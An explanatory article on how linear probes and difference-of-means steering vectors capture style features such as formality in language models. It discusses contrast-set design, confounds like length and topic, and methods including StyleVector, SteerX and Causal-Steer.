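# Linear probes and steering vectors for style in language models

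## Style features, activations and directions

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers that carry information about the style of the text so far as well as its subject. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that estimates one property of a text, such as its formality, from those numbers. A *steering vector* is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to the model's numbers during generation to make the output, for example, more or less formal. Researchers use probes to find out what a model represents, and steering vectors to change how it writes without retraining it. They usually build both from two groups of texts, one with the property and one without.

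### What counts as a style feature

The common definition splits a text into *content*, what the writer conveys, and *style*, how the writer conveys it. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger, 2021), a survey of automatic rewriting, opens with this split. Content includes topic, facts, entities and events. A *style feature* is any property of how the text is written, such as formality, tone, wordiness or frequent use of semicolons. Formality is the standard example. *Text Style Transfer* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) pairs an invitation to hang out on Sunday afternoon with an email that arranges a meeting on Sunday afternoon, as similar content in two styles. The content also differs slightly, since hanging out is not the same as having a meeting.

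A program can count some style features directly. *Low-Level Linguistic Controls for Style Transfer and Content Preservation* (2019) proposes defining literary style by the frequencies of personal pronouns, prepositions and punctuation marks, on the ground that these do not depend on content. Such counts capture habits that an author mostly did not choose. Troiano and colleagues call these styles unintended and distinguish them from intended styles, which a writer adapts to an audience and a purpose.

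A *register* is the variety of language used in a particular kind of situation, such as legal prose or casual chat. It combines many style features and tends to vary with subject matter, since people in a courtroom talk about the law. Linguists do not agree on how to distinguish register from genre or style. Register complicates measurement because contracts and chat messages differ in vocabulary, sentence length, layout and topic all at once.

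Sentiment is only partly a matter of style. Troiano and colleagues point out that changing "awesome pizza" to "awful pizza" reverses the meaning of a sentence but hardly changes its manner. Changing the emotion of a text can also change its meaning. In one of their examples, a frightened driver was about to knock down a pedestrian, and in the joyful version the driver wanted to knock the pedestrian down. The same is true of persona, the character or background that a text projects. They reproduce a rewrite from British to American English that replaces the BMA (the British doctors' association) with the F.D.A. (the American drug regulator), so the sentence credits a study to a different body.

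Researchers still treat all of these as styles largely because labelled data exist for them. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that sentiment is arguably not style, and that most of the methods they survey can be applied to any labelled dataset. Success with sentiment is weaker evidence about style than success with formality, because the output may make a different claim.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

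A model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is an *activation*. Early steering experiments used GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 48 layers, and each activation contains 1,600 numbers.

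Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them:

r(next layer) = r(this layer) + update

The running vector r is the *residual stream*. Part of each update comes from attention, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at a single token can reflect the tone of a whole paragraph. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get a score for every possible next token. It picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

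Each layer adds to the residual stream without overwriting it, so a vector added at layer 16 remains part of the input to layers 17 to 48 unless one of those layers cancels it.

### Features as directions

The case for capturing formality in a single vector rests on the *linear representation hypothesis*: neural networks represent features as directions in the space of activations, and the distance along a direction gives the strength of the feature. Older models that gave each word one fixed vector supplied the classic illustration. The vector for "queen" lies close to the vector for "king" plus a male-to-female vector, which serves for other pairs too. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) offers a compact formal version, in which an activation h is the sum of one vector per concept:

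h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

In this view, the activation for a curt legal refusal would be the sum of vectors for law, refusing, curtness, and so on.

Why would a deep, nonlinear system organise itself so simply? Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, trace it to the architecture. The model computes its next-token scores by a linear map, and attention also passes information between tokens through linear maps. If such a map can recover a feature in every context, they argue, the relevant information must lie in a fixed subspace that does not depend on context. Where that subspace is a single line, the activation splits into

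h = αd + η

with d the fixed direction, α the strength of the feature in this context and η everything else, perpendicular to d. As a check they trained a two-layer model on modular division and replaced its linear output with a small nonlinear network. That network reached about 95% accuracy in runs where a linear probe on the same activations managed about 20%. The argument has an "if" in it, though. It covers features that the linear maps can recover, and only experiment can settle whether wordiness is one of them.

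In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). The strong version looks false, because studies of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B found the days of the week arranged in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute and therefore uninformative, since evidence for one feature in one model does not carry over to others. They conclude that a claim of linearity has a definite meaning only when the model, layer, feature definition and dataset are specified. The studied features they list include sentiment but not formality or wordiness.

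A probe's accuracy can depend on how the feature is defined. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a model trained to continue records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a stone was black or white reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The model encoded the information by player rather than by color. A human label such as "formal" may likewise fail to match the distinction a model encodes. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, attributes much of the unevenness in steering results to this kind of mismatch, where a single direction approximates the target poorly.

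### Reading a feature and adding one

A linear probe computes a score from an activation h:

score = w · h + b

Here w is a vector of weights learned from labelled examples, b is a constant, and the dot means "multiply matching coordinates and add up the results". A positive score might mean formal and a negative one casual. Steering changes the activation instead:

h′ = h + λv

where v is the steering vector and λ is the *steering strength*. A widely used recipe for v is the *difference of means*:

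v = (mean activation of the formal texts) − (mean activation of the casual texts)

Suppose activations have two coordinates, and those of formal texts average (2, 1) while those of casual texts average (0, 1). Then v = (2, 0). A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = −1 scores the formal mean at 1 and the casual mean at −1, so its dividing line runs halfway between them. A new activation (1, 3) scores 0, which puts it on that line. Adding half of v (λ = 0.5) gives (1, 3) + (1, 0) = (2, 3), which scores 1, the same as the formal mean. The second coordinate stays at 3. With λ = 1, steering would move the casual mean to the formal mean, and a negative λ moves activations in the casual direction.

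The weights w and the vector v point the same way in this example, but they do not have to. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives the example of a feature for cats and a feature for happiness whose vectors are not perpendicular. A probe can still read "cat" perfectly if the probe is perpendicular to the happiness vector. However, a probe that reads a feature perfectly can be a poor steering vector. Suppose one unit of formality adds (1, 0) to an activation and one unit of length adds (1, 1). The probe w = (1, −1) reads formality exactly, because it scores 1 on the first vector and 0 on the second. But adding (1, −1) to an activation adds two units of formality and removes one unit of length.

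Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, found the first steering vectors by gradient descent, the step-by-step optimisation that also trains models. They searched for a separate vector for each sentence. Adding that vector to the activations of a small GPT-2 with frozen weights made the model reproduce the sentence, with a score above 99 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of word overlap. They also subtracted averages. The mean vector for 100 negative restaurant-review sentences minus the mean for 100 positive ones, scaled by a factor λ, could turn positive sentences negative. In 2023 Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, in *Activation Addition*, dropped the optimisation. They ran GPT-2-XL on a pair of contrasting prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other and added the result, typically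 multiplied by 3 to 15, while the model continued an unrelated text. Because a vector from a single pair also reflects that pair's particular wording, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs. Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024), in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, applied averaging to styles that included Shakespearean English.

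### What a difference of means contains

Subtracting one average from another removes only what the two groups have in common. If activations are sums of feature vectors, as the hypothesis has it, then the difference of means is also a sum:

v = (gap in average formality) × d(formality) + (gap in average length) × d(length) + (gap in average legal content) × d(law) + …

The difference between the two groups' mean activations has a term for every feature the model represents, and a term is zero only when both groups have the same average for that feature. Collecting more texts reduces chance differences between the groups but does not remove systematic ones.

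In the worked example, the second coordinate could track length. If the formal texts are also longer, their mean might be (2, 3) while the casual mean stays at (0, 1). The difference between the means is then v = (2, 2), and adding half of it moves (1, 3) to (2, 4). The text becomes longer as well as more formal, but a researcher who measures only formality would count this as a success and miss the change in length. The formal and casual texts together make up a *contrast set*, and a property that varies along with the intended feature, as length does here, is a *confound*.

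In ordinary text, topic is often correlated with the feature a vector is meant to capture. Hu and colleagues observe that most people love pizza, so a review that discusses pizza is probably positive. A "positive sentiment" vector from restaurant reviews may therefore partly represent pizza. Authorship is also correlated with topic. In *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022) warn that a model which learns style by deciding whether two texts share an author may learn topics instead, because an author often returns to the same subjects.

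The obvious remedy is the *matched pair*, two items with the same content but different styles. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) describes the ideal as pairs that differ in only one underlying concept. Panickssery and colleagues use pairs whose text comes very close to this ideal. Both items in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the final answer letter, A or B. They reason that keeping everything else the same cancels the confounds. They also report that the activations always separate by letter, whether or not they separate by the behaviour under study. The effect of the letter averages out only if A marks the behaviour as often as B does.

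Using the same topic word in both prompts does not guarantee that subtracting their activations will remove the topic. Turner and colleagues subtracted the activations for "I hate talking about weddings" from those for "I love talking about weddings", and the resulting vector steered text towards weddings. Attention mixes the earlier "love" or "hate" into the activation for "weddings", so that activation differs between the prompts and the topic does not cancel.

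## How contrast sets are built

What a difference of means contains depends on how a researcher chooses the two groups of texts. There are five main ways to choose them. From the loosest match of content to the tightest, they compare:

1. unrelated texts with different style labels
2. a person's text with a language model's answer to the same prompt
3. one model's answers to the same question under opposite instructions
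4. two versions of the same text
5. the activations that one text produces in a model before and after the model trains on a style

### Unrelated texts with style labels

The easiest contrast set to build is a dataset whose texts already have labels. Konen and colleagues used Yelp restaurant reviews labeled positive or negative, and GoEmotions, which has 58,000 Reddit comments in 27 emotional categories. The positive and negative reviews do not come in matched pairs.

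For Yelp reviews, the subtraction cancels features shared by both labels, such as the English language and the general subject of restaurants. Topics that appear more often with one label, such as pizza in positive reviews, stay in the vector along with sentiment.

When a dataset has many style labels, the researcher must choose which styles to subtract from the target. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) computes a vector for each layer from the mean activations of one target style, such as joy, and any number of contrast styles. The result depends on the contrast styles as much as on the target. A joy vector built against anger and sadness mostly separates pleasant from unpleasant writing, while one built against neutral comments also separates emotional from unemotional writing.

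The choice of samples can also limit where a vector applies. Konen and colleagues trained some of their vectors by gradient descent, and to save computing time they excluded samples longer than 50 characters from that training. They applied the limit to all labels, so it did not create a confound between them, but vectors trained on such short remarks may not suit a long essay. They did not apply the limit to their difference-of-means vectors.

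### A person's text and a model's answer

No dataset contains a second version of a user's headlines with the user's habits removed. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, therefore generated one. Their method, StyleVector, starts from a user's history, which consists of prompts x and the texts y that the user wrote in response. For example, x might be an article and y the user's headline for it. GPT-3.5 Turbo answers each prompt as well, which gives a supposedly neutral text ŷ. The model that they want to steer, Llama-2-7B-chat, then reads the prompt followed by the user's text and, separately, the prompt followed by the neutral text. The vector is the average difference between the activations at the last token:

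v = average over the history of [h(x, y) − h(x, ŷ)]

Both texts answer the same prompt, so subtraction cancels much of the subject matter, but not what the user added from personal knowledge. Headlines leave little room for such additions, while product reviews leave a lot. The prompt for a review contains the rating, a product description and a summary of the review, but GPT-3.5 Turbo has no access to details the prompt omits, such as the user's blender breaking after a week. Zhang and colleagues accept that their subtraction may not separate style from content completely. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* that such vectors keep enough content to make a model imitate the user's topics.

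The method also treats the model's answer as free of style. But chat models have writing habits of their own. When Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, steered two models towards dozens of traits, bullet points, step-by-step structure and a formal tone were among the easiest to produce, and they suggest that such traits follow tendencies the models already have. The user's text and the neutral text therefore differ in two ways at once:

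user − model = (user − average person) + (average person − model)

StyleVector is meant to capture the first bracket. The second bracket is the difference between human and model writing, which is the same for every user on comparable prompts. A vector that contained only the second bracket would still make the output sound less like a chatbot, and so would probably bring it closer to any human reference text.

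Zhang and colleagues support their reading with a linear probe that separates a user's texts from the neutral ones with an AUC above 0.85 at every layer. (AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random user text above a random neutral text, so 0.5 is chance.) However, a probe that only distinguished human writing from model writing would also do well on this test. A stronger test would be to separate one user's texts from those of other users.

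Some of their other results do point to individual habits. The users' vectors form clusters, which a component common to all users could not produce. Users in one cluster tend to start headlines with a number and end them with a note such as "(PHOTOS)". Users in another use dashes, but the sample headlines for that cluster are all about American politics, so the cluster may be due to topic.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT rewrite a user's old headlines in an exclamatory tone, then recomputed the steering vector. The steered headline then ended with an exclamation mark. When GPT instead removed the colons from the old headlines, the steered headline lost its colon. A model had written both sides of these contrast sets, so a difference between human and model writing cannot explain the changes. However, this is a single case, and punctuation is easy to copy.

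One possible fix is to subtract the average of all users' vectors from each user's vector, which removes the second bracket if the users answered similar prompts. Chen and colleagues' method, GLASS, instead shows the model examples by other users before it writes each negative text. These examples may move its answer closer to human writing, but a person still wrote every positive text and a model wrote every negative one.

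### Selecting the user's characteristic words

Much of what a person writes is not characteristic of that person. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SteerX*, try to find the part that is before they build a vector. They take one text from a user's history and score each of its tokens by how much the user's other texts help a language model to predict it:

Δ = log p(token | other texts by the user, prompt) − log p(token | prompt)

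They keep tokens that score at least 1.0 for film reviews and 0.7 for Reddit posts. With natural logarithms, a score of 1.0 means that the user's other texts make the token about 2.7 times as likely.

Suppose a user's film review contains the words "the", "gem" and "zombie". The model gives "the" a probability of 0.31 with the user's other reviews and 0.30 without them, so Δ is about 0.03 and the word drops out. For "gem" the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.005, so Δ is about 1.4 and the word stays. If the user mostly reviews horror films, "zombie" might rise from 0.002 to 0.012, and with a Δ of about 1.8 it would stay too. The score selects words that are more typical of the user than of everyone, whether they reflect style or topic. Zhao and colleagues call the selected tokens "preference-driven" rather than stylistic.

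The selected tokens are fragments, so a larger model turns them into a fluent description of the user's preferences. The final vector is a weighted average of two differences:

v = average of [γ(user's text − neutral text) + (1 − γ)(description − neutral text)]

where each term stands for an activation. Zhao and colleagues set γ to 0.4 for reviews and 0.1 for Reddit posts, so the description has 60% or 90% of the weight. Since a model writes both the description and the neutral text, the second difference should contain less of the contrast between people and models. But it has a confound of its own. One description notes that the user's reviews "often include quantifiable observations, such as star ratings". That is a sentence about reviews, while the neutral text is a review. The vector may therefore contain the difference between analysing a writer and writing.

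SteerX's gains over StyleVector were small. Zhao and colleagues tested two sizes of the Qwen3 model on two tasks and measured overlap with the user's real text using METEOR, a word-matching score from 0 to 1. SteerX raised the score in three of the four cases, by at most 0.0044, and lowered it by 0.0008 in the fourth. It helped more when they applied it to a method that adjusts the model's next-token scores instead of its activations. With that method, the selected tokens helped even without the description, and adding the description improved the results further.

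### Opposite instructions for the same questions

A researcher who wants a general style, such as formality, can ask one model to write both sides. This is the persona-vector pipeline, which comes from the 2025 paper *Persona Vectors* and originally targeted character traits such as evil and sycophancy. Subbiah and colleagues applied it to writing traits that included similes, rhetorical questions, all-caps emphasis and the style of a children's book. As they ran it, the pipeline has four steps:

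1. A strong model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, writes instructions to show the trait, instructions to avoid it, and questions on varied subjects, such as what makes a good cup of coffee.
2. The model that they want to steer answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and collected 5,000 answers per trait.
3. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scores each answer for the trait from 0 to 100. Positive examples must score above 50 and negative examples below 50.
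4. They average the activations over all tokens of the answers on each side and subtract.

The model answers the same questions under both instructions, so the topics of the questions cancel, as do any habits the model shows under both. All other effects of the instruction remain in the vector. For example, an instruction to write like a children's book may shorten the sentences and also bring in talking animals. Because the comparison includes no human writing, the vector reflects the model's stereotype of the style, which may differ from how people write in it.

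Vectors from the same pipeline can also have different starting points, because the meaning of "avoid" varies by trait. An answer that avoids rhetorical questions is just an ordinary answer, so the vector runs from the default to the trait. An answer that avoids formality may be casual, and the vector then runs from one extreme to the other.

The judge removes answers in which the model ignored its instruction, but it does not remove confounds such as length. A formal answer passes whether it has 50 words or 500. Filtering can also introduce a new confound. If the model stays formal about tax law when told to be casual, the filter discards its "casual" answers on tax law and keeps the formal ones, so the difference between the two sets partly reflects tax law. Discarding both answers whenever one fails would prevent this. There is also less evidence that the judge is reliable for style, because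 the original check against human ratings covered evil, sycophancy and hallucination, not similes or capital letters.

Subbiah and colleagues found that many of their vectors lost strength when moved from short questions with short answers to summaries and emails. They suggest that the vectors contain aspects of the trait that depend on the task.

### Two versions of the same text

Parallel texts hold the content constant much more closely, because someone has rewritten each passage in another style. Konen and colleagues used 18,395 sentences of Shakespeare and the same number in modern English. *Style or Content?* (2026) uses English Bible translations aligned verse by verse. The people, the events and most of the claims in such a pair cancel, leaving everything the translator changed.

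That can be a lot, even in a short message. Here is a matched pair for formality:

- Formal: "I regret to inform you that I will be unable to attend the meeting on Thursday, as I am unwell."
- Casual: "Hey, can't make it Thursday, I'm sick. Sorry!"

Both messages say that the writer is ill and will miss something on Thursday. They also differ in these ways:

| Property | Formal message | Casual message |
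|---|---|---|
| Words | 20 | 8 |
| Sentences | 1 | 2 |
| Facts | names a meeting | names no event |
| Likely situation | an email to a superior | a text message to a friend |
| Emotion | restrained regret | a quick, warm apology |
| Greeting | none | "Hey" |
| Contractions | none | 2 |
| Final punctuation | full stop | exclamation mark |

Some of these differences are accidental and average towards zero over many pairs. For example, the casual message in another pair might mention the meeting while the formal one leaves it out. The difference in length remains after averaging because polite formulas add words to almost every formal message.

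A more closely matched pair is "I am unable to attend the meeting on Thursday because I am unwell" and "I can't come to the meeting on Thursday because I'm sick." The two sentences share the same facts and structure, and they have 13 and 11 words. The remaining difference in length comes from the wording, because "can't" is shorter than "am unable to". But this pair also captures less of the difference in formality. It leaves out the greeting, the polite formula and the clipped grammar, so a vector from such pairs would capture mainly vocabulary and contractions. Closer matching removes confounds but also narrows the style. Whether a greeting is part of informality or a confound depends on the researcher's definition.

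Parallel texts take a lot of work to produce, and for some features almost none exist. For example, an explanation of magnetism for a child has to leave out things that one for a physicist would include, so the two cannot have quite the same content.

### The same text before and after style training

In *Causal-Steer*, Wang, Yao and Chen (2026) run the same text through two versions of a model, rather than two texts through one model. The versions differ in their training for a style, such as formality. They argue that the text's content should cancel, leaving only the effect of the style training.

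First, they train two adapters on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one on formal texts and one on informal texts. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, which the training adjusts while the model's original weights stay fixed. Besides learning to produce the texts, each adapter learns from a contrastive loss. For the formal adapter, this loss compares a formal text a with another formal text p and with several informal texts n:

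loss = −log [ exp(sim(a, p)/τ) / ( exp(sim(a, p)/τ) + Σ exp(sim(a, n)/τ) ) ]

Here sim is the similarity of two texts' internal representations, and τ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The loss falls when the representations of formal texts are similar to each other and different from those of informal texts. If the formal texts cover many topics, the adapter has to rely on what they share.

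Second, they run each formal text d through the model with and without the formal adapter and subtract:

Δv(d) = f(model with adapter, d) − f(original model, d)

The function f averages the output of one layer's MLP, the part of the layer that processes each token separately, over the tokens of the response. The differences for the informal texts and the informal adapter are computed in the same way, and their sign is reversed so that all the differences should point towards formality.

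Third, they reduce noise with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They keep eight directions and describe each difference by its coordinates along them.

The fourth step is to combine the differences by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Outliers affect it less than they affect the average. In one dimension it is the ordinary median, so for the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 it is 3, while the average is 22. Mapping this point back to the full activation space gives the steering vector.

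Does the content really cancel? Not entirely. For a small change ΔW in the weights, Wang and colleagues approximate the change in activation as

Δh(d) ≈ J(d) · ΔW

where the matrix J(d) says how sensitive the activation is to each weight. This matrix depends on the text d, so each difference still carries a trace of its text, and the aggregation has to average it out. They also define f as an average over *generated* tokens. If each version of the model writes its own answer to a prompt, then only the prompt is the same on both sides, and the wording of the answers differs.

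The adapter's training data is a bigger problem. The subtraction removes the content of the text that passes through the model, but not what the adapter learned from its training texts. If the formal texts are mostly about law, then legal vocabulary helps the adapter produce them and also reduces the contrastive loss. Wang and colleagues observe this kind of learning in a competing method, which blends the weights of two style adapters. Its answers had about 100 tokens, like its training data, while the other methods produced about 500. They take this as a sign that their own vector has no such artefacts. But they capped all answers at 512 tokens, so this comparison would hardly reveal a vector that made answers longer.

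The noise reduction also rests on a doubtful assumption. Wang and colleagues model each difference as a constant style vector plus noise that depends on the text, and they expect the style to appear among the directions of greatest variance. But a constant has no variance, and principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first, which would remove the style vector. The style survives the projection only if its strength varies from text to text, if it overlaps with the directions in which the noise varies most, or if the software skips the subtraction.

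### What Causal-Steer achieved

Wang and colleagues mainly tested their method, Causal-Steer, on conceptual complexity, or how advanced an explanation is. They built the vector from question-and-answer texts of graded difficulty and applied it to 100 questions from ELI5, a dataset of requests for simple explanations. GPT-4.1 rated the difficulty of the answers from 1 to 10. Answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 8.42 when steered towards complexity and 2.77 when steered towards simplicity. Three human annotators compared the answers to 50 questions with those of two other methods and chose Causal-Steer as the best 65.3% of the time for complex answers and 59.3% for simple ones.

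On formality, the method scored 8.61 in the formal direction and 2.22 in the informal one. An ordinary difference of means, also averaged over all response tokens, scored 6.83 and 2.30, so the method's advantage was large in the formal direction and negligible in the informal one. The formality data came from 16,000 parallel sentence pairs, which GPT-4.1 had converted into questions with two answers each, so this experiment does not show that the method works without parallel texts.

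A variant that used only the simple texts, with one adapter and no contrastive loss, tests that claim better. It scored 8.40 and 2.80, almost the same as the full method. In this variant, the original model served as the other side of the contrast, so the vector, like StyleVector's, contains whatever distinguishes the simple texts from the model's default answers, including length and layout if those differ.

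Conceptual complexity is also partly a matter of content, so steering it can change what an answer claims. When the question was whether magnetic or electric fields influence space and time, the simple answer was that they don't change spacetime directly, while a more complex one was that their energy contributes to its curvature. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering towards simplicity lowered the rating for scientific accuracy to 4.06 out of 10, while the method that blends adapters kept it at 7.26.

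Wang and colleagues then removed one component at a time. The last column below is the complex score minus the simple score, so a larger number means a wider range of control.

| Version | Difficulty, steered to complex | Difficulty, steered to simple | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 8.42 | 2.77 | 5.65 |
| No contrastive loss | 8.24 | 3.01 | 5.23 |
| No same-input difference | 7.90 | 2.85 | 5.05 |
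| No principal components | 8.18 | 2.81 | 5.37 |
| Average instead of geometric median | 8.24 | 2.82 | 5.42 |
| Last token only | 4.26 | 4.73 | −0.47 |

The same-input difference, the central idea of the method, accounts for about 0.6 points of range. Leaving out the principal components reduced the range only slightly but lowered the accuracy of the simple answers from 6.85 to 5.20, so the projection seems to help in practice, although the argument for it is weak. Taking the activation from the last token alone eliminated the control, and steering towards complexity produced slightly easier answers than steering towards simplicity.

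### Which tokens to average

The choice of token matters because a style may be visible at some tokens and not at others, and each activation also contains much about its own token. The last token is an exclamation mark in the casual message above and a full stop in the formal one, so the difference between the activations at those tokens includes the difference between the two punctuation marks. Over a whole answer, the meanings of individual words tend to average out, while a trait such as formality recurs from sentence to sentence.

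The last token is a sensible choice when the two texts differ only there, as in the pairs used by Panickssery and colleagues, which were identical up to the final answer letter. In free text, the last token receives information from earlier tokens through attention, but this may not include information about the text's wordiness or tone.

Wang and colleagues also tested this choice on Panickssery and colleagues' method. With the last token, steering Qwen gave difficulty scores of 5.37 for complex and 4.18 for simple. With the average over all response tokens, the scores were 8.00 and 2.85. Averaging widened the range from 1.19 to 5.15, close to Causal-Steer's 5.65. A method that used the main direction of variation as its vector, instead of the mean difference, still failed with averaging. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the small dataset.

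A similar comparison by Chen and colleagues shows a larger gap but is harder to interpret. Part of their method passes a user's activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set, and then averages the results. On a task of writing titles for scientific papers, averaging over all tokens gave a ROUGE-L score, a measure of overlap with the user's real title, of 0.4064, while using the last token gave 0.0001. The unsteered model scored 0.3880, so steering with the last-token vector ruined the output. Because this vector involved no subtraction, the result is weak evidence about last-token differences. StyleVector uses such differences and still improves on the unsteered model, including on headlines and titles of about ten tokens, where the last token is never far from the rest of the text.

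If both texts in a pair begin with the same prompt, their activations at the prompt tokens are identical, because attention carries information only forwards. The differences there are zero, so including 300 prompt tokens in an average with 100 response tokens would shrink the vector to a quarter of its length without changing its direction. If the prompts contain opposite instructions, averaging over them would add the activations for the instruction words themselves, such as "formal" and "casual". Leaving the prompt out of the average only partly solves this, because attention can still carry the instruction into the response tokens if it is in the context when the researcher records the activations. The vector may then represent being told to write formally as well as formal writing.

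Averaging activations within each text first, then across texts, gives every text equal weight. Pooling the tokens of all texts instead gives a 500-token essay ten times the weight of a 50-token note, so a few long texts can dominate the vector. Length remains a confound with either method because the average for a longer text includes later token positions. To remove it, the researcher has to match the lengths of the texts.

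## What a linear probe for style measures

Researchers use linear probes to find the layers where a style is easiest to detect, and sometimes to predict the side effects of steering. Even if a probe separates formal texts from casual ones 97% of the time, that accuracy alone does not show that the model represents formality or uses it when it writes.

### Training a probe

Training a probe for formality takes six steps:

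1. Label the texts and divide them into a training set, a development set for choosing settings and a test set. Both texts of a matched pair must go into the same set, or the probe will have seen the content of its test texts.
2. Run each text through the model, whose weights stay fixed, and record the activations at one layer.
3. Turn the activations of each text into one vector, usually by averaging over its tokens or taking the last one.
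4. Rescale every coordinate so that it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the training texts.
5. Fit the probe's weights w and constant b on the training set.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every layer, choose the best layer on the development set, and measure that probe's accuracy on the test set.

Rescaling matters because some coordinates have very large values. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), a study of probes in 25 language models, recorded values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with around 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. The separate test set matters because trying eight settings on each of a model's 32 layers produces 256 probes, and the best score among them is partly due to luck.

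When the labels are two groups, the usual probe is a logistic regression. It converts the score w · h + b into a probability p that the text is formal, and training minimises

loss = −(1/N) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + κ‖w‖²

where N is the number of texts and y is 1 for a formal text and 0 for a casual one. When the label is a quantity, such as average word length, the usual probe is a ridge regression, which minimises

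loss = Σ (y − w · h − b)² + κ‖w‖²

The last term in both penalizes large weights, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. Activations have thousands of coordinates, and a linear probe trained on fewer texts than coordinates can nearly always fit any labels, even random ones. The penalty limits this, but a probe's accuracy on its own training texts still means very little.

### Why a probe and a difference of means point in different directions

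Ridge regression has an exact solution, which Li and Subramani use for their linear probes:

w = (XᵀX + κI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Each row of X is the activation of one text, and I is the identity matrix. Suppose that the two groups are the same size, that the activations average zero overall, and that y is +1 for formal texts and −1 for casual ones. Then Xᵀy is the sum of the formal activations minus the sum of the casual ones, which is N/2 times the difference of means v. So

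w = (N/2) (XᵀX + κI)⁻¹ v

The probe vector w is the difference of means v, corrected for the way the coordinates vary together. If the coordinates vary equally and independently within each group, the correction changes only the length of the vector. A very large κ has the same effect, because κI is then much larger than XᵀX. Otherwise w and v point in different directions.

For example, let the first coordinate track formality and the second track length. Within each group, both have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Formal texts average 2 units higher on the first coordinate and 1 unit higher on the second, so v = (2, 1). Without a penalty, the probe points along (1, 0) and gives length no weight. The correlation already predicts a length gap of 0.5 × 2 = 1 from the formality gap, so adding length would not improve the separation between the groups.

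Now suppose the researcher matches the groups for length, so that the difference of means, v = (2, 0), has no length component. The probe still points along (2, −1). Long texts tend to score high on the first coordinate in both groups, and subtracting length cancels some of that variation. Adding this w to the activations would make the text shorter as well as more formal, although the two groups had the same average length. Logistic regression has no exact formula, but it makes the same kind of correction.

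### Sentiment and Shakespeare in Alpaca-7B

In 2024 Konen and colleagues probed Alpaca-7B, Stanford's chat model based on Meta's first LLaMA. On 10,000 Yelp sentences, probes for positive or negative sentiment reached an AUC of at least 0.97 from layer 3 onwards and were almost perfect at layers 18 to 20. The best probe for distinguishing Shakespearean from modern English reached 0.96, and probes for six emotions in Reddit comments reached about 0.90. The Shakespeare figure is more relevant here because sentiment is only partly a matter of style.

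The emotion result depended heavily on the amount of data. With 89 comments instead of about 2,000, the AUC for activations at layer 19 fell from 0.90 to 0.74. In that small sample, the steering vectors that Konen and colleagues trained by gradient descent were easier to classify than the activations, with an AUC of 0.82. Elsewhere the activations were easier to classify, and the researchers say the exception may be a statistical anomaly.

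Konen and colleagues used the probing results to choose which layers to steer, and a small preliminary steering test had pointed to the same layers. But for sentiment, the probes hardly distinguish between layers, since all but the first few score between 0.97 and 1. The score may already be high at layer 3, where the model has done little processing, because words such as "delicious" and "rude" reveal the sentiment of most reviews. Konen and colleagues compared the activations with trained steering vectors, but a comparison with a classifier that sees only the words would have shown how much the model adds.

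### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes read parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave each distinct word one of 45 tags at random and used the same tag wherever the word occurred. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Their measure, *selectivity*, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

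| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network is only 0.1 points better at parts of speech but more than 20 points better at memorising, which is a good argument for linear probes. Li and Subramani found the same tendency in newer models. Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, the linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise individual words.

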